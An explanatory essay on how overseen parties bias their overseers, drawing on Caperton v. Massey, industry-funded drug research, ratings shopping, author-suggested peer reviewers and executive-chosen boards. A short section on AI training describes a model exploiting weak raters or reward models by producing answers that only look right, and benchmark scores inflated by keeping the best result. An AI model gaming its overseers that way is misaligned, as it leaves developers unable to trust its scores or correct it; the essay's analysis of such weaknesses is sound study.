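# When the Overseen Party Can Influence Who Oversees It

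## What it means to influence one's own oversight

Oversight means judging the conduct of one party on behalf of another. Shareholders rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, the public relies on judges and regulators, and the people who train an AI system rely on human raters and other AI models to score its output. These arrangements work poorly when the party being judged helps choose the judge. An old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa* ("no one should be judge in their own cause"), covers the extreme case, in which a party judges itself. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the maxim back to Justinian's code. In June 2009, the US Supreme Court ruled on the less extreme case, in which a party chooses its judge, in a dispute between two coal businesses.

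In August 2002 a West Virginia jury found that A. T. Massey Coal had deceived Hugh Caperton and his mining companies and interfered with their contracts, and awarded them $50 million. Massey's remaining hope was an appeal to the state's highest court, which had five justices. One of them, Warren McGraw, stood for re-election in 2004, before Massey filed its appeal. According to the opinions on Justia's page for *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), Massey's chairman and chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed McGraw's challenger, a lawyer named Brent Benjamin. Blankenship gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to Benjamin's campaign committee and almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed McGraw, and spent just over $500,000 on mailings and advertisements. The total of about $3 million was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined and three times what his own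 committee spent. Benjamin won by 382,036 votes to 334,301.

Caperton asked Benjamin three times to withdraw from the case, and Benjamin refused each time. In November 2007 the court threw out the verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority. Two other justices withdrew before the rehearing. One did so after photographs surfaced of him with Blankenship on the French Riviera. The other had criticised Blankenship's part in the election and withdrew at Massey's request. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, picked their replacements. The replacements voted on opposite sides, and Massey won again, three to two.

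The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Under Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion, a judge must withdraw when someone with a personal stake in a case had "a significant and disproportionate influence" in putting that judge on the bench, by raising money for the election or running the campaign, while the case was under way or clearly about to begin. The test depends on these circumstances, and the opinion did not find that Benjamin was biased. It also noted that nobody alleged a bargain between donor and judge. A court compares the contribution with the campaign's total receipts and the total spent in the election, and considers its apparent effect on the result, but need not find that the money decided the election. Timing counted heavily against Massey because the verdict came before the election and it was foreseeable that the winner would review it. Kennedy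 linked this to the maxim, writing that similar fears of bias arise when, without the other side's consent, "a man chooses the judge in his own cause".

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, listed forty questions that the test leaves open, including how much money is too much and how long the probability of bias lasts. He also doubted that Blankenship had chosen Benjamin. Benjamin's campaign controlled only $1,000 of the money. A group with large contributions from plaintiffs' lawyers spent about $2 million on the other side, all but one of the state's major newspapers endorsed Benjamin, and McGraw had given a speech that many observers thought ruinous. The voters may simply have preferred Benjamin. The objection has some force, and it applies wherever an overseen party sways a choice that someone else formally makes, because nobody can repeat the choice without that influence to see whether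 the result changes.

In November 2009 the West Virginia court took up the appeal a third time, without Benjamin, and Massey won by four votes to one, as the West Virginia Record reported in *Massey victorious as controversial $50M case comes to end in W.Va*. The majority held, as the court had twice before, that a clause in a 1997 coal supply contract obliged Caperton to sue in Virginia. The dissenter, Workman (2009), in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Company*, accused the majority of announcing eight new points of law and applying them retroactively to reach the result it wanted. The outcome was the same without Benjamin, but that hardly settles whether he was partial, since only one justice from the 2008 panel sat on the new one. The case illustrates how little one can infer from a verdict about how the judges were chosen.

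Courts have used the 2009 ruling sparingly. *Drawing the Due Process Line* (Parker, 2023) found that it was still the only time the Supreme Court had required a judge to withdraw because of election events. Nevada's highest court let a judge hear an alimony dispute after one spouse had given $5,000 to the judge's re-election fund, 7% of the total. A Colorado appeals court let a trial judge stay on a case although a lawyer at one side's firm had put $224,000 into a campaign to remove that judge. In many state supreme courts, a justice challenged by a litigant decides whether to withdraw.

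### Three roles and six means of influence

Every case of this kind has three roles. The *principal* is the party that oversight is meant to serve, here the people of West Virginia, who need courts that apply the law evenly. The *overseer* is whoever judges on the principal's behalf, here a justice. The *overseen party* is the person, firm or AI system being judged, here Massey, with Blankenship acting in its interest. An overseen party usually hopes for *leniency*, a verdict more favourable than an accurate one, and can seek it by influencing *overseer selection*, the process that decides who the overseer is and how long they stay.

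An overseen party can influence its own oversight in six ways. It can appoint the overseer or sway whoever does, as Blankenship swayed voters and as chief executives do when they propose candidates for the boards that supervise them. It can pay the overseer, as companies pay their auditors. It can choose among existing overseers, as a bond issuer does when it picks a rating agency. It can remove an overseer it dislikes, which Blankenship's money also did, since electing Benjamin meant unseating McGraw. It can shape the pool of potential overseers by affecting who enters or prospers in the profession that supplies them, without picking any individual. Or it can build the overseer, by designing the agency that will regulate it or training the AI model that will score its work.

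Some of these means work indirectly. On payment, Parker compares two Supreme Court cases. In 1927 the Court disqualified an Ohio mayor who tried petty offences and received a fee, $12 in that case, only if he convicted. In 1972 it disqualified another mayor, who received nothing personally, because fines and fees from the mayor's court supplied 40 to 50% of the town's revenue. In both cases the money gave the mayor a reason to convict, so payment can bias an overseer towards severity as readily as towards leniency, depending on which verdict brings in the money. The threat of removal can influence overseers even if nobody is dismissed. Vermeule describes how Arizona's governor and state senate ousted the chair of an independent commission on electoral districts in 2011, and observes that open confrontations are rare because commissioners who expect one will adjust beforehand. Building the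 overseer allows the same control at an earlier stage. Vermeule reviews an argument that politicians who create a neutral districting commission will rig its powers, procedures and membership to get the districts they would have drawn themselves.

### Selecting an overseer and persuading one

Bribery, persuasion and deception change the verdict an existing overseer would have given, and they tend to leave traces, such as a payment, a false document or a sudden change of mind. An overseen party can instead select an overseer who already agrees with it, and then it has no need to interfere with that person's judgment. The overseer is sincere, would have given the same verdict unprompted, and passes any test of integrity. The bias comes from the absence of people who would have judged differently, whose verdicts are not available for comparison. The more candidates there are, and the more their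 views differ, the more lenient an honest overseer the party can find.

The arguments in the Caperton case mostly concerned how a donor's support might change a judge. Caperton argued that Benjamin would feel a debt of gratitude, and Parker adds the fear of losing a large backer before the next campaign. But a donor could gain an advantage without either motive, by supporting a candidate whose honest reading of the law already favoured companies like the donor's. Benjamin's repeated assurances of impartiality could then be true, and the other side would still face a judge whom its opponent had picked for his legal views.

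In one case from medicine, the influence seems to have come mainly through selection. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disagreement among cardiologists in the late 1970s over drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard warned that the drugs could be dangerous and tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks instead of years. Manufacturers funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. Morganroth, whose views on method were the same before and after the funding, kept publishing and gained influence in the field, and suppression of irregular beats became the standard measure of success. A randomised trial reported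 in 1989 that the drugs greatly raised the risk of death. Estimates of the number of patients killed run to tens of thousands or more. In the terms used above, the researchers were overseers of the drugs, the manufacturers were the overseen party, and the companies shaped the pool of overseers by choosing whose work to fund.

Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation to show that a funder can skew a group's conclusions without swaying any researcher's judgement, even unconsciously. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one with an average success rate of 50% and the other of 45%. Each runs trials of whichever treatment currently seems better, shares the results with neighbours, and updates by Bayes's rule. Each also has a method with its own randomly drawn error, so some methods make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company funds every researcher whose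 method puts the worse treatment's success rate above 48%. The funding pays for more trials but doesn't change anyone's beliefs or methods. Researchers who run more trials supply more of the shared evidence, and newcomers are more likely to adopt their methods. With company funding, the group settled on the better treatment less often, and larger grants made this worse. The effect disappeared when every researcher had the same method, because the company could no longer select among methods. A neutral funder didn't help if it rewarded the most productive researchers, because the company's grants had already made the researchers it favoured more productive.

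A simulation like this shows that selection alone can bias a field of honest researchers, but not how much of the bias in real research comes from selection. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) drops the assumption that the company knows each researcher's leanings in advance. The company instead learns from results as they arrive, and it still shifts the consensus, though a second funder that gives grants at random counteracts the effect. The paper also notes that in reviews of real clinical trials, industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do, yet score at least as well on standard quality checks. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would other practices the paper lists, such as testing a drug against a poor alternative or leaving bad results unpublished. In either case, someone who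 inspected the studies one at a time for misconduct could miss the bias.

### Why overseen parties have a say at all

Vermeule argues that the law often has good reasons to give overseen parties a part in the process, because impartiality competes with other things that principals want. One of these is knowledge. The people with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn about it, and agencies often recruit staff with close ties to the industries they regulate because outsiders lack the specialised knowledge. Legislators who draw their own districts know those districts better than a commission of outsiders would, even if they use the knowledge to protect their seats. Principals also want to save money and time. Local tennis tournaments hire referees only for the final rounds and let the players call the lines in earlier ones, and federal judges rule first on requests for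 their own withdrawal partly because bringing in a second judge takes time. It can also seem fair for the firm whose conduct creates the need for oversight to pay for it, and a firm that pays will expect some say in how it is overseen.

A less familiar reason to let the overseen party choose its overseer is that overseers differ in what they are good at, and the overseen party often knows best which of them can follow its work. An insurer can tell which auditors understand insurance reserves, while a government department assigning auditors from a list might not be able to. But the overseen party can also use a free choice to find a lenient overseer, and from outside this looks much like finding a competent one.

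In some settings, nobody neutral is available to make the choice. If legislators do not draw the electoral districts, someone appointed by politicians will. Vermeule concludes that objecting to a self-interested chooser settles nothing until someone has compared the biases of every available arrangement. The comparison can also favour the overseen party's choice when the other side agrees to it, which is why courts enforce contract clauses that fix in advance where disputes will be heard. Massey finally won on such a clause, though it had never been a party to the contract. In practice, the principal must weigh how much accuracy it loses to leniency against how much it gains from an overseer who understands the work.

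### How people and models judge AI systems

Developers of AI language models first train a model to predict text and then adjust it using feedback on its answers. The developer or a contractor hires *raters*, who see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so the developer uses them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. A common method fits the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developer then trains the first model further so that its answers score higher.

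Developers also use *evaluator models*, which are AI models that assess outputs against written criteria. These can replace raters in training, and they help human testers inside and outside the company test finished models. During training, the model being trained is the overseen party, the people training it are the principal, and the raters, reward models and evaluator models are overseers. Training can exploit a weak overseer even if the model intends nothing, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that only look right. The developer recruits the raters and builds the reward model, and it becomes an overseen party too when outsiders test the finished model.

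## How much leniency choosing an overseer buys

An overseen party that can choose its overseer may collect several verdicts and use the most lenient, or it may keep one overseer dependent on it for future work. Simple models give a rough estimate of each advantage, and economists have modelled what it costs a principal to stop an overseer from taking bribes. Academic journals provide a real measurement, because many let authors suggest reviewers for their papers.

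### Keeping the best of several verdicts

Suppose a manufacturer needs a safety certificate and several laboratories offer to test its product. Each laboratory's score equals the product's true quality plus a random error. The errors are normally distributed and average zero, so no laboratory is biased. They also have the same standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from the true quality. The manufacturer buys several scores and publishes only the highest. Seeking out the overseer who will give the most favourable verdict is called *opinion shopping*. On average, the highest of three scores is 0.85 standard deviations above the true quality, the highest of five is 1.16 above, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above.

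Many certificates record only a pass. If the product's true quality lies one standard deviation below the pass mark, a single laboratory picked at random passes it 16% of the time. The chance that five laboratories all fail it is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one passes it 58% of the time.

| Verdicts collected (N) | Average excess of the best verdict over the truth, in standard deviations | Approximation √(2 ln N) | Chance that a product one standard deviation below the bar passes at least once |
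|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 82% |

The approximation in the third column is common, but it is accurate only for very large N. For five verdicts it overstates the gain by about half, and even for a thousand it gives 3.72 instead of 3.24.

The manufacturer gains less from choosing its laboratory under either of two changes to the assumptions. First, the laboratories may share some of their error, perhaps because they all use the same flawed test. The manufacturer can then exploit only the error that differs between them. When half the error variance is shared, the highest of five scores averages 0.82 standard deviations above the truth instead of 1.16. Second, the manufacturer may have to commit to one laboratory before it sees any score. Its gain is then the figure in the table multiplied by the correlation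 between its forecast and the verdict. With a correlation of 0.3, picking the most promising of five laboratories gains about 0.35 standard deviations.

Repeated testing by a single overseer has the same effect if only the best result counts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for AI models with this feature. In each round, an evaluator measures every developer's model on a set of standard tests, with an unbiased random error, and a model's published score changes only if the new one is higher. After the simulation's 40 rounds, a model that never improved would have a published score about 2.2 standard deviations above its true ability. Longer tests reduce the problem, since quadrupling the number of questions halves the error's standard deviation. The simulation assumes that published scores never fall, and does not test whether results reach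 the public this way.

### Fear of losing the client

None of this requires an overseer to be dishonest. An overseer who wants to keep a client has a further reason for leniency, and a short calculation shows how strong it can be. Let R be the yearly profit from the client and d the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of profit received a year from now. If the client stays for good, its future business is worth dR + d²R + d³R and so on, which adds up to dR/(1−d). Let q be the added chance that a true report loses the client, p the chance that someone detects a shaded report, and L the penalty for it, including any harm to the overseer's reputation. An overseer who cares only about money shades the report when

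q × dR/(1−d) > p × L.

If an overseer earns a yearly profit of 10 from a client and has a discount factor of 0.9, the client's future business is worth 90. If an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the overseer 45 on average. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty for a dishonest report must exceed 225 to make honesty more profitable, which is more than 22 years of profit from that client.

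Doubling the chance of detection to 40% halves the necessary penalty, from 225 to 112.5. Shortening the relationship helps much more. If the overseer can serve only one more year whatever it reports, the business at stake falls from 90 to 9 and the necessary penalty from 225 to 22.5. If the overseer is assigned and the client cannot change the assignment, as in a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, q is zero, and any penalty with some chance of detection outweighs the gain from shading.

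Taking away one client's choice of overseer may not reduce the penalty needed for honesty to zero. The overseer still loses business by reporting truthfully if other clients hear that it is strict and can choose someone else. The calculation also leaves out conscience, which would make many overseers honest at far lower penalties.

### Paying an overseer not to collude

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an overseer who might take money to keep quiet. A principal hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to watch the agent. The agent knows how easy it finds the work, but the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but cannot forge. Proof that the work is easy would let the principal pay the agent less for the same output, so the agent is willing to pay the supervisor to hide it.

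The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for handing over the proof as the agent could offer for silence. If concealment is worth 100 to the agent and secret payments are easy, the reward must be 100. If the agent can bribe only with favours that lose 40% of their value in the transfer, 60 is enough. A supervisor who finds such proof in a quarter of inspections then earns an average reward of 25 per inspection in the first case and 15 in the second.

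The principal can recover some of that by cutting the supervisor's basic salary. But Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk and wants extra money to accept pay that depends on luck. The possibility of collusion therefore costs the principal money even when nobody colludes, so hiring a supervisor may not be worthwhile. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) identifies whether to hire one as a key question in the models that followed Tirole's.

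Their own model has no collusion, but oversight can still fail because investigating takes effort and the principal can only keep or dismiss an overseer. If overseers learn whether a policy succeeded before they judge the official responsible for it, none of them investigates. Each keeps the official after a success and dismisses the official after a failure, which the principal could have done without overseers.

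Tirole's reward works only on a supervisor who has found something, so it doesn't help when the overseen party picks a supervisor who is unlikely to find anything.

### Whether readers can see through a chosen verdict

People who rely on verdicts may know all this and adjust, so opinion shopping would do little harm if it were done openly. A reader who knows that a published score is the best of five can correct it by subtracting 1.16 standard deviations. The corrected score is more accurate than a single laboratory's, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1, because the highest of five scores varies less than a single score.

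Readers cannot correct a verdict accurately when they do not know how many the company collected. Suppose half of all companies ask one laboratory and half ask five. Readers who know only these proportions subtract the average excess, 0.58, from every verdict. They then underrate the companies that asked once by 0.58 and overrate the others by the same amount, so every company has a reason to ask several laboratories.

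Letting companies try several laboratories also makes a bare pass less informative, even to readers who allow for it. If half of all products lie one standard deviation above the bar and half one below, a product that passes at a single random laboratory has an 84% chance of being good. If every company can try five laboratories, that chance falls to 63%. Sensible readers will lower their confidence to match, but they still cannot tell which passing products are bad.

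The theory of ratings shopping applies this reasoning to bonds, whose issuers commonly pay for their own credit ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every rating agency gives an unbiased estimate and that issuers publish the most favourable one they receive. For simple assets the agencies nearly agree, so shopping gains little. For complex assets their estimates vary more (a larger standard deviation), so published ratings rise even though no agency has changed its standards. Adding agencies (a larger N) raises published ratings further. The result depends on investors failing to correct for this selection, which the model assumes but does not test.

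*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a market in which some investors take ratings at face value and others understand the agencies' incentives. Agencies inflate ratings more readily when a larger share of investors is trusting or when they expect inflation to damage their reputation less. Both conditions plausibly hold in a boom, when investors are confident and few defaults expose bad ratings. A later version of the paper (2010) combines three conflicts: agencies want business, issuers can buy only the ratings they like, and some investors are trusting. Competition among agencies can then make matters worse because it gives issuers more ratings to choose from.

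Reputation restrains overseers in these models, but by a variable amount. It is part of the penalty L in the client-retention condition, but the other side of the inequality includes the overseer's reputation among clients, who may prefer someone lenient. Which of the two is stronger depends on how soon errors come to light and who assigns the next job.

### Reviewers suggested by authors

Peer review allows a more direct test. An author submitting a manuscript suggests reviewers, and the journal's editor decides whom to invite. The author must name people before seeing any verdict, and the editor can ignore the suggestions, so the gain in leniency should fall well short of the best-of-N figures.

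Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, analysed 23,964 reviews of 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. They converted the recommendations, from rejection to acceptance, into evenly spaced scores. Reviewers suggested by authors scored manuscripts 0.42 standard deviations higher than reviewers found by editors. Suggested reviewers may have received better manuscripts, but when both kinds of reviewer scored the same manuscript, the gap was still 0.22 standard deviations. Authors can produce gaps of this size even if they can only weakly predict which reviewers will be lenient.

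Two other studies also found that reviewers suggested by authors were more lenient than those chosen by editors. Schroter, Tite and colleagues (2006), in *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication*, collected 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten medical journals. Each manuscript had at least one reviewer of each kind. Author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance in 57% of cases and rejection in 13%, compared with 46% and 24% for editor-chosen reviewers. Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006), in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, examined 100 pairs of reviews. Author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance 47 times and rejection 10 times, compared with 35 and 23 for editor-chosen reviewers. By the final round, after authors had responded to the comments, the two groups nearly agreed.

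In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020) studied 38,250 reports on grant applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Here too, reviewers nominated by applicants gave higher scores than other reviewers. The gap was 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or 0.49 after adjustment for differences such as research field and the applicant's age.

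Reviewers suggested by authors may rate papers more favourably without being too lenient. Schroter and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that authors suggest experts who recognise the importance of the work, while reviewers chosen by editors may be uninterested or even want it rejected. In that study and the one by Wager and colleagues, raters who did not know who had suggested each reviewer judged the two groups' reviews to be equally good. The editors at *PLOS ONE* rated the suggested reviewers' work slightly lower, but they knew which reviewers they had picked. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, tried to control for quality by counting how often other researchers later cited each paper. Across 1,145 reviews of 552 manuscripts at an atmospheric science journal, the reviewers chosen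 by editors still rated papers 30 to 42% less favourably. But citations are a poor measure of quality, and nobody has a true score for each manuscript, so these studies are stronger evidence that the two groups differ than that either group is wrong.

Personal ties explain at most part of the difference. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018), which also draws on neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, reports that reviewers who had written a paper with an author scored manuscripts 0.42 points better in the first round than reviewers at least three steps away in the co-author network. Co-authors of co-authors scored them only 0.09 points better. But the Swiss foundation had already excluded nominees who had published with the applicant in the previous five years or worked at the same institution, and its remaining nominees were still much more generous.

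Pessoa and Pressé (2023), in *How many submissions are needed to discover friendly suggested reviewers?*, argue that authors cannot really tell which reviewers will be kind. In their simulation, an author suggests three names at a time, drawn from a pool of ten, and the editor always uses one of them alongside a neutral reviewer. The author sees only how many of the two anonymous reports were positive. Even if friends always approve and rivals always object, the author needs hundreds of submissions to tell friends from rivals. But real authors also know their colleagues from conferences, citations and old disputes, and the *PLOS ONE* data suggest that they use this knowledge well. Authors there could name reviewers they opposed, and editors nearly always complied. On the 42 manuscripts where an opposed reviewer was used anyway, alongside one the editor chose, the opposed reviewer's score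 was 0.80 points lower. That gap is more than three times as large as the one between suggested reviewers and editors' choices.

Publishing reviewers' comments did not remove the leniency at the atmospheric science journal, though the journal usually does not publish their formal ratings. Signed reviews might increase it, because the author learns who was generous. Schroter and colleagues found a larger gap at the *BMJ*, where authors knew their reviewers' names, but the estimate was very imprecise. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, compared 800 reports from three journals and found suggested reviewers more favourable whether or not authors knew who they were.

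Editors can see which reviewers the author suggested, so they can discount those reviewers' opinions, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In two of the three journals that Kowalczuk and colleagues studied, the other reviewer's opinion predicted the final decision better than the suggested reviewer's did; in the third there was no significant difference. In the 106 manuscripts where Schroter and colleagues found that the two kinds of reviewer disagreed, editors sided with each kind almost equally often. They accepted 30 of the 75 manuscripts that the suggested reviewer rated more favourably, and 7 of the 31 that the editor's chosen reviewer rated more favourably. Discounting would produce the opposite pattern, although with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

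Acceptance rates differ more. *PLOS ONE* accepted 89% of manuscripts reviewed only by people the authors had suggested and 67% of those reviewed only by editors' choices. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* (2026), which covers more than 35,000 submissions to 37 physical science journals, reports acceptance rates of 89% for manuscripts with only suggested reviewers, 78% for those with a mixture and 61% for those with none. These groups contain different manuscripts, and editors may be more willing to use an author's suggestions when a paper already looks sound. When both kinds of reviewer judged the same manuscript, the publisher found a smaller difference, with suggested reviewers recommending rejection 12% of the time and editors' choices 18%. AIP Publishing still lets authors suggest reviewers and advises editors to combine them with their own choices, while *PLOS ONE* and the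 Swiss foundation have ended the practice.

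## Executives who choose their directors

A company's directors oversee its chief executive on behalf of the shareholders. They set the executive's pay and can dismiss him or her. The executive often helped choose the directors and works with them for years, whereas an author deals with a suggested reviewer over a single manuscript.

### How a director reaches the board

When a seat falls vacant at a large American company, the board's nominating committee looks for candidates. The board puts its choices on a slate, which shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. There are usually as many candidates as seats, so shareholders can withhold support but have nobody else to vote for. Dissident shareholders occasionally run rival candidates. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) points out that the company's slate almost always wins when they don't. Whoever shapes the slate therefore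 largely decides who sits on the board.

Chief executives can suggest names, meet the candidates and approve the slate before shareholders see it. Until 2002, many also sat on the nominating committee or ran companies that had none. *CEO networks and the labor market for directors* (Kim, Fahlenbrach and Low, 2023) cites a 2016 survey of directors about where boards find candidates. Almost 90% named the board's own network, 60% named search firms and 52% named management. Only 18% named investors, whom directors are supposed to represent.

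Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared companies by whether the chief executive had a formal part in nominations, either by sitting on the nominating committee or because there was no such committee. Companies where the chief executive took part appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When these companies appointed an independent director, the share price reacted less favourably than at other companies. In the working-paper version, Shivdasani and Yermack add that these independent appointees more often sat on many other boards, which leaves less time for each. The share-price result suggests that investors distinguished between directors who all met the formal definition of independence, though investors may also have been reacting badly to the kind of company that lets its chief executive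 pick directors.

Directors may have sensible reasons to give the executive a say. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, model the choice of new directors as a bargain between the chief executive and the existing board. The executive's bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he or she is compared with possible successors, judging from past results. Suppose they expect the executive to earn the company $10 million a year more than any replacement would. The executive can demand a share of that gain through higher pay or new directors who will monitor less closely. If close monitoring is worth $3 million a year to shareholders, the directors do better to give it up than to lose the executive. An executive with poor results lacks this bargaining power, so the directors fill the vacancies with independent people.

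In this model, a board that the executive helped to choose can still do its job, because the executive can weaken it only after doing well. The model also explains why simple comparisons between companies mislead. If success weakens boards and failure strengthens them, companies with independent boards will tend to be those that have done badly, as Fracassi and Tate (2012) observe in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*. Shareholders bear a risk, because directors concede seats in response to past results and the new directors stay if results turn bad.

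### Co-opted directors

Coles and colleagues measured the chief executive's influence by the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. They call these directors *co-opted* and the share *co-option*. The measure doesn't take into account who proposed each director, so it will count some whom the executive never wanted. The sample covers large, mid-sized and smaller American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010, almost 19,000 company-years. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, and 47% were co-opted.

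Ordinary turnover is enough to produce a figure like that. If a board of nine replaces one randomly chosen director each year, each director who was there when the executive arrived has an 8/9 chance of staying through any given year. The expected co-opted share after t years is therefore 1 − (8/9)^t, which is 11% after one year, 30% after three, 45% after five and 51% after six. If the longest-serving director always left first, the executive would reach a majority in year five. Half the executives in the sample had served six years or more.

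Coles and colleagues found that the independent share of the board stayed near 69% however long the executive had served. But independent directors who had joined under the executive steadily replaced those who had been there before, a shift that the independent share alone does not show.

The main result is that dismissal depended less on share performance when more directors were co-opted. Boards are more likely to remove an executive after the company's shares do badly, and the strength of that link is a fair test of whether directors are paying attention. At average co-option, an annual return 10 percentage points worse relative to the market raised the chance of dismissal by about 13% of its usual level. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, roughly eight co-opted directors on a ten-seat board instead of five, the same shortfall raised it by only about 5%. On a fully co-opted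 board, the link nearly vanished.

Pay also rose with co-option. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 7% higher pay, or about $345,000 a year. Executives' pay was no more closely tied to the share price, and by some measures less so, so the extra money doesn't seem to compensate them for bearing more risk. The same increase in co-option was associated with capital spending 3% higher relative to its average, which would be consistent with executives expanding the company for their own benefit. This result is less certain, because it appeared when Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time but not when they compared companies within an industry. They also could not tell whether the extra spending hurt shareholders.

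Independent directors who joined the board after the executive took office behaved no differently from other co-opted directors. When a board had more independent directors who predated the executive, dismissal was more closely linked to results and the executive's pay was lower. These directors made up about a third of the average board. The overall share of independent directors, which regulators had focused on, explained little about dismissals or pay.

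Researchers usually cannot see why an executive left, and Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, including those of people who fell ill or took a better job. In the same regressions, companies with more co-opted boards lost executives under 60 more often overall, which is odd if co-option protects them. This may be because co-option tends to grow until the executive leaves, so departures happen in years when it is high.

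### What the 2002 independence rules did

After a series of corporate scandals, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq adopted rules in 2002 that required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added independent directors. Because these directors joined under the sitting executive, they counted as co-opted, so the rules raised co-option at the companies they were meant to reform. For example, if a board of nine has four independent directors and three co-opted ones, adding two independent directors raises independence from 44% to 55% and co-option from 33% to 45%.

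The rule was useful to Coles and colleagues because it raised co-option for a reason unrelated to any executive's performance. But the same reforms made other changes, such as requiring fully independent audit committees, that could have affected dismissals and pay directly. The researchers estimated this direct effect using companies that already met the rule, then subtracted it from the results for companies that had to add directors. This assumes that the other reforms affected both groups equally.

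Co-option still predicted higher pay, and it still predicted a weaker link between results and dismissal, though only at the 10% significance level. The effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from zero. The test is better evidence for the direction of the two remaining effects than for their size, because the estimates are too large to take literally. The pay estimate implies that an executive would earn more than twice as much if the board went from having no co-opted directors to having only co-opted directors, compared with roughly a quarter more in the ordinary comparison.

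### Rival explanations

Long-serving executives have more co-opted boards, and they may also have more power for other reasons. Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure in every comparison, then repeated the analysis using only the part of co-option that tenure does not predict. The pay result barely changed. The dismissal result weakened, and lost statistical significance when they also let other features of the board affect the link. Tenure on its own did not predict higher pay or investment, so it cannot account for the whole pattern. Inexperience among new directors did not account for it either.

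A harder objection follows from the bargaining model. An executive with a long record of success will have a co-opted board, but a sensible board would also forgive such a person one bad year, because one year is weak evidence against ten good ones. Directors who were simply well informed would then look lenient. The 2002 test is the best answer available, since the rule increased co-option regardless of executives' records, but of the two results that survived the test, the one on dismissal is weaker.

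Other economists argue that a friendly board is worth having. Directors advise executives as well as judging them, and executives may hide bad news from directors who could fire them for it. A board the executive trusts might hear of trouble sooner. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary results that fit this view, in which market value rose with co-option at companies where the executive's specialised knowledge matters most, such as those that spend heavily on research.

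Fracassi and Tate tested whether directors with ties to the chief executive help or hurt a company on balance. They studied 2,083 American companies between 2000 and 2007, looking for ties through other boards, past employers, universities, clubs and charities. More powerful chief executives were more likely to gain directors with such ties. That could be harmless, because an executive may know better than a search firm who would make a good director. So Fracassi and Tate looked at what happened when directors died or retired, events that mostly have little to do with recent performance. Company value rose after the loss of a director with ties to the executive, both in absolute terms and relative to companies that lost a director without such ties.

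Companies with many ties also bought other companies more often, and their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. These losses were concentrated in companies where shareholders had weak rights, so a friendly board seems to do less harm when investors have other ways to discipline the executive. Some companies may still gain from a friendly board.

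The ties that Fracassi and Tate counted existed before the director joined, and they may matter more than any gratitude the director feels afterwards. Kim and colleagues studied directors who gained a second board seat at a company where the chief executive of their first company had connections. Nobody records such favours, so they inferred from the connections that the executive had recommended the director. If gratitude were a strong motive, these directors should have become more lenient towards that executive, but the study found no sign of this in pay or dismissals, and shareholders did not vote against the directors. A second seat is a smaller favour than the first, but the result suggests that executives gain more from choosing sympathetic directors than from doing them favours.

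### Taking nominations away from the executive

The 2002 exchange rules also required nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. Coles and colleagues report that the share of companies where the executive sat on the nominating committee, or where no committee existed, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010. Co-option still predicted pay and dismissals after they controlled for the executive's formal role. Fracassi and Tate found that boards became more independent after the reforms, but the share of directors with ties to the chief executive did not measurably change.

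An independent committee can exclude the executive from its meetings without ending the executive's influence. Its members may have joined the board under that executive, they look for candidates in a network that includes the executive, and they have good reason to ask whether the executive could work with a candidate. The figures do not show that the committees are useless, since ties might have grown without them.

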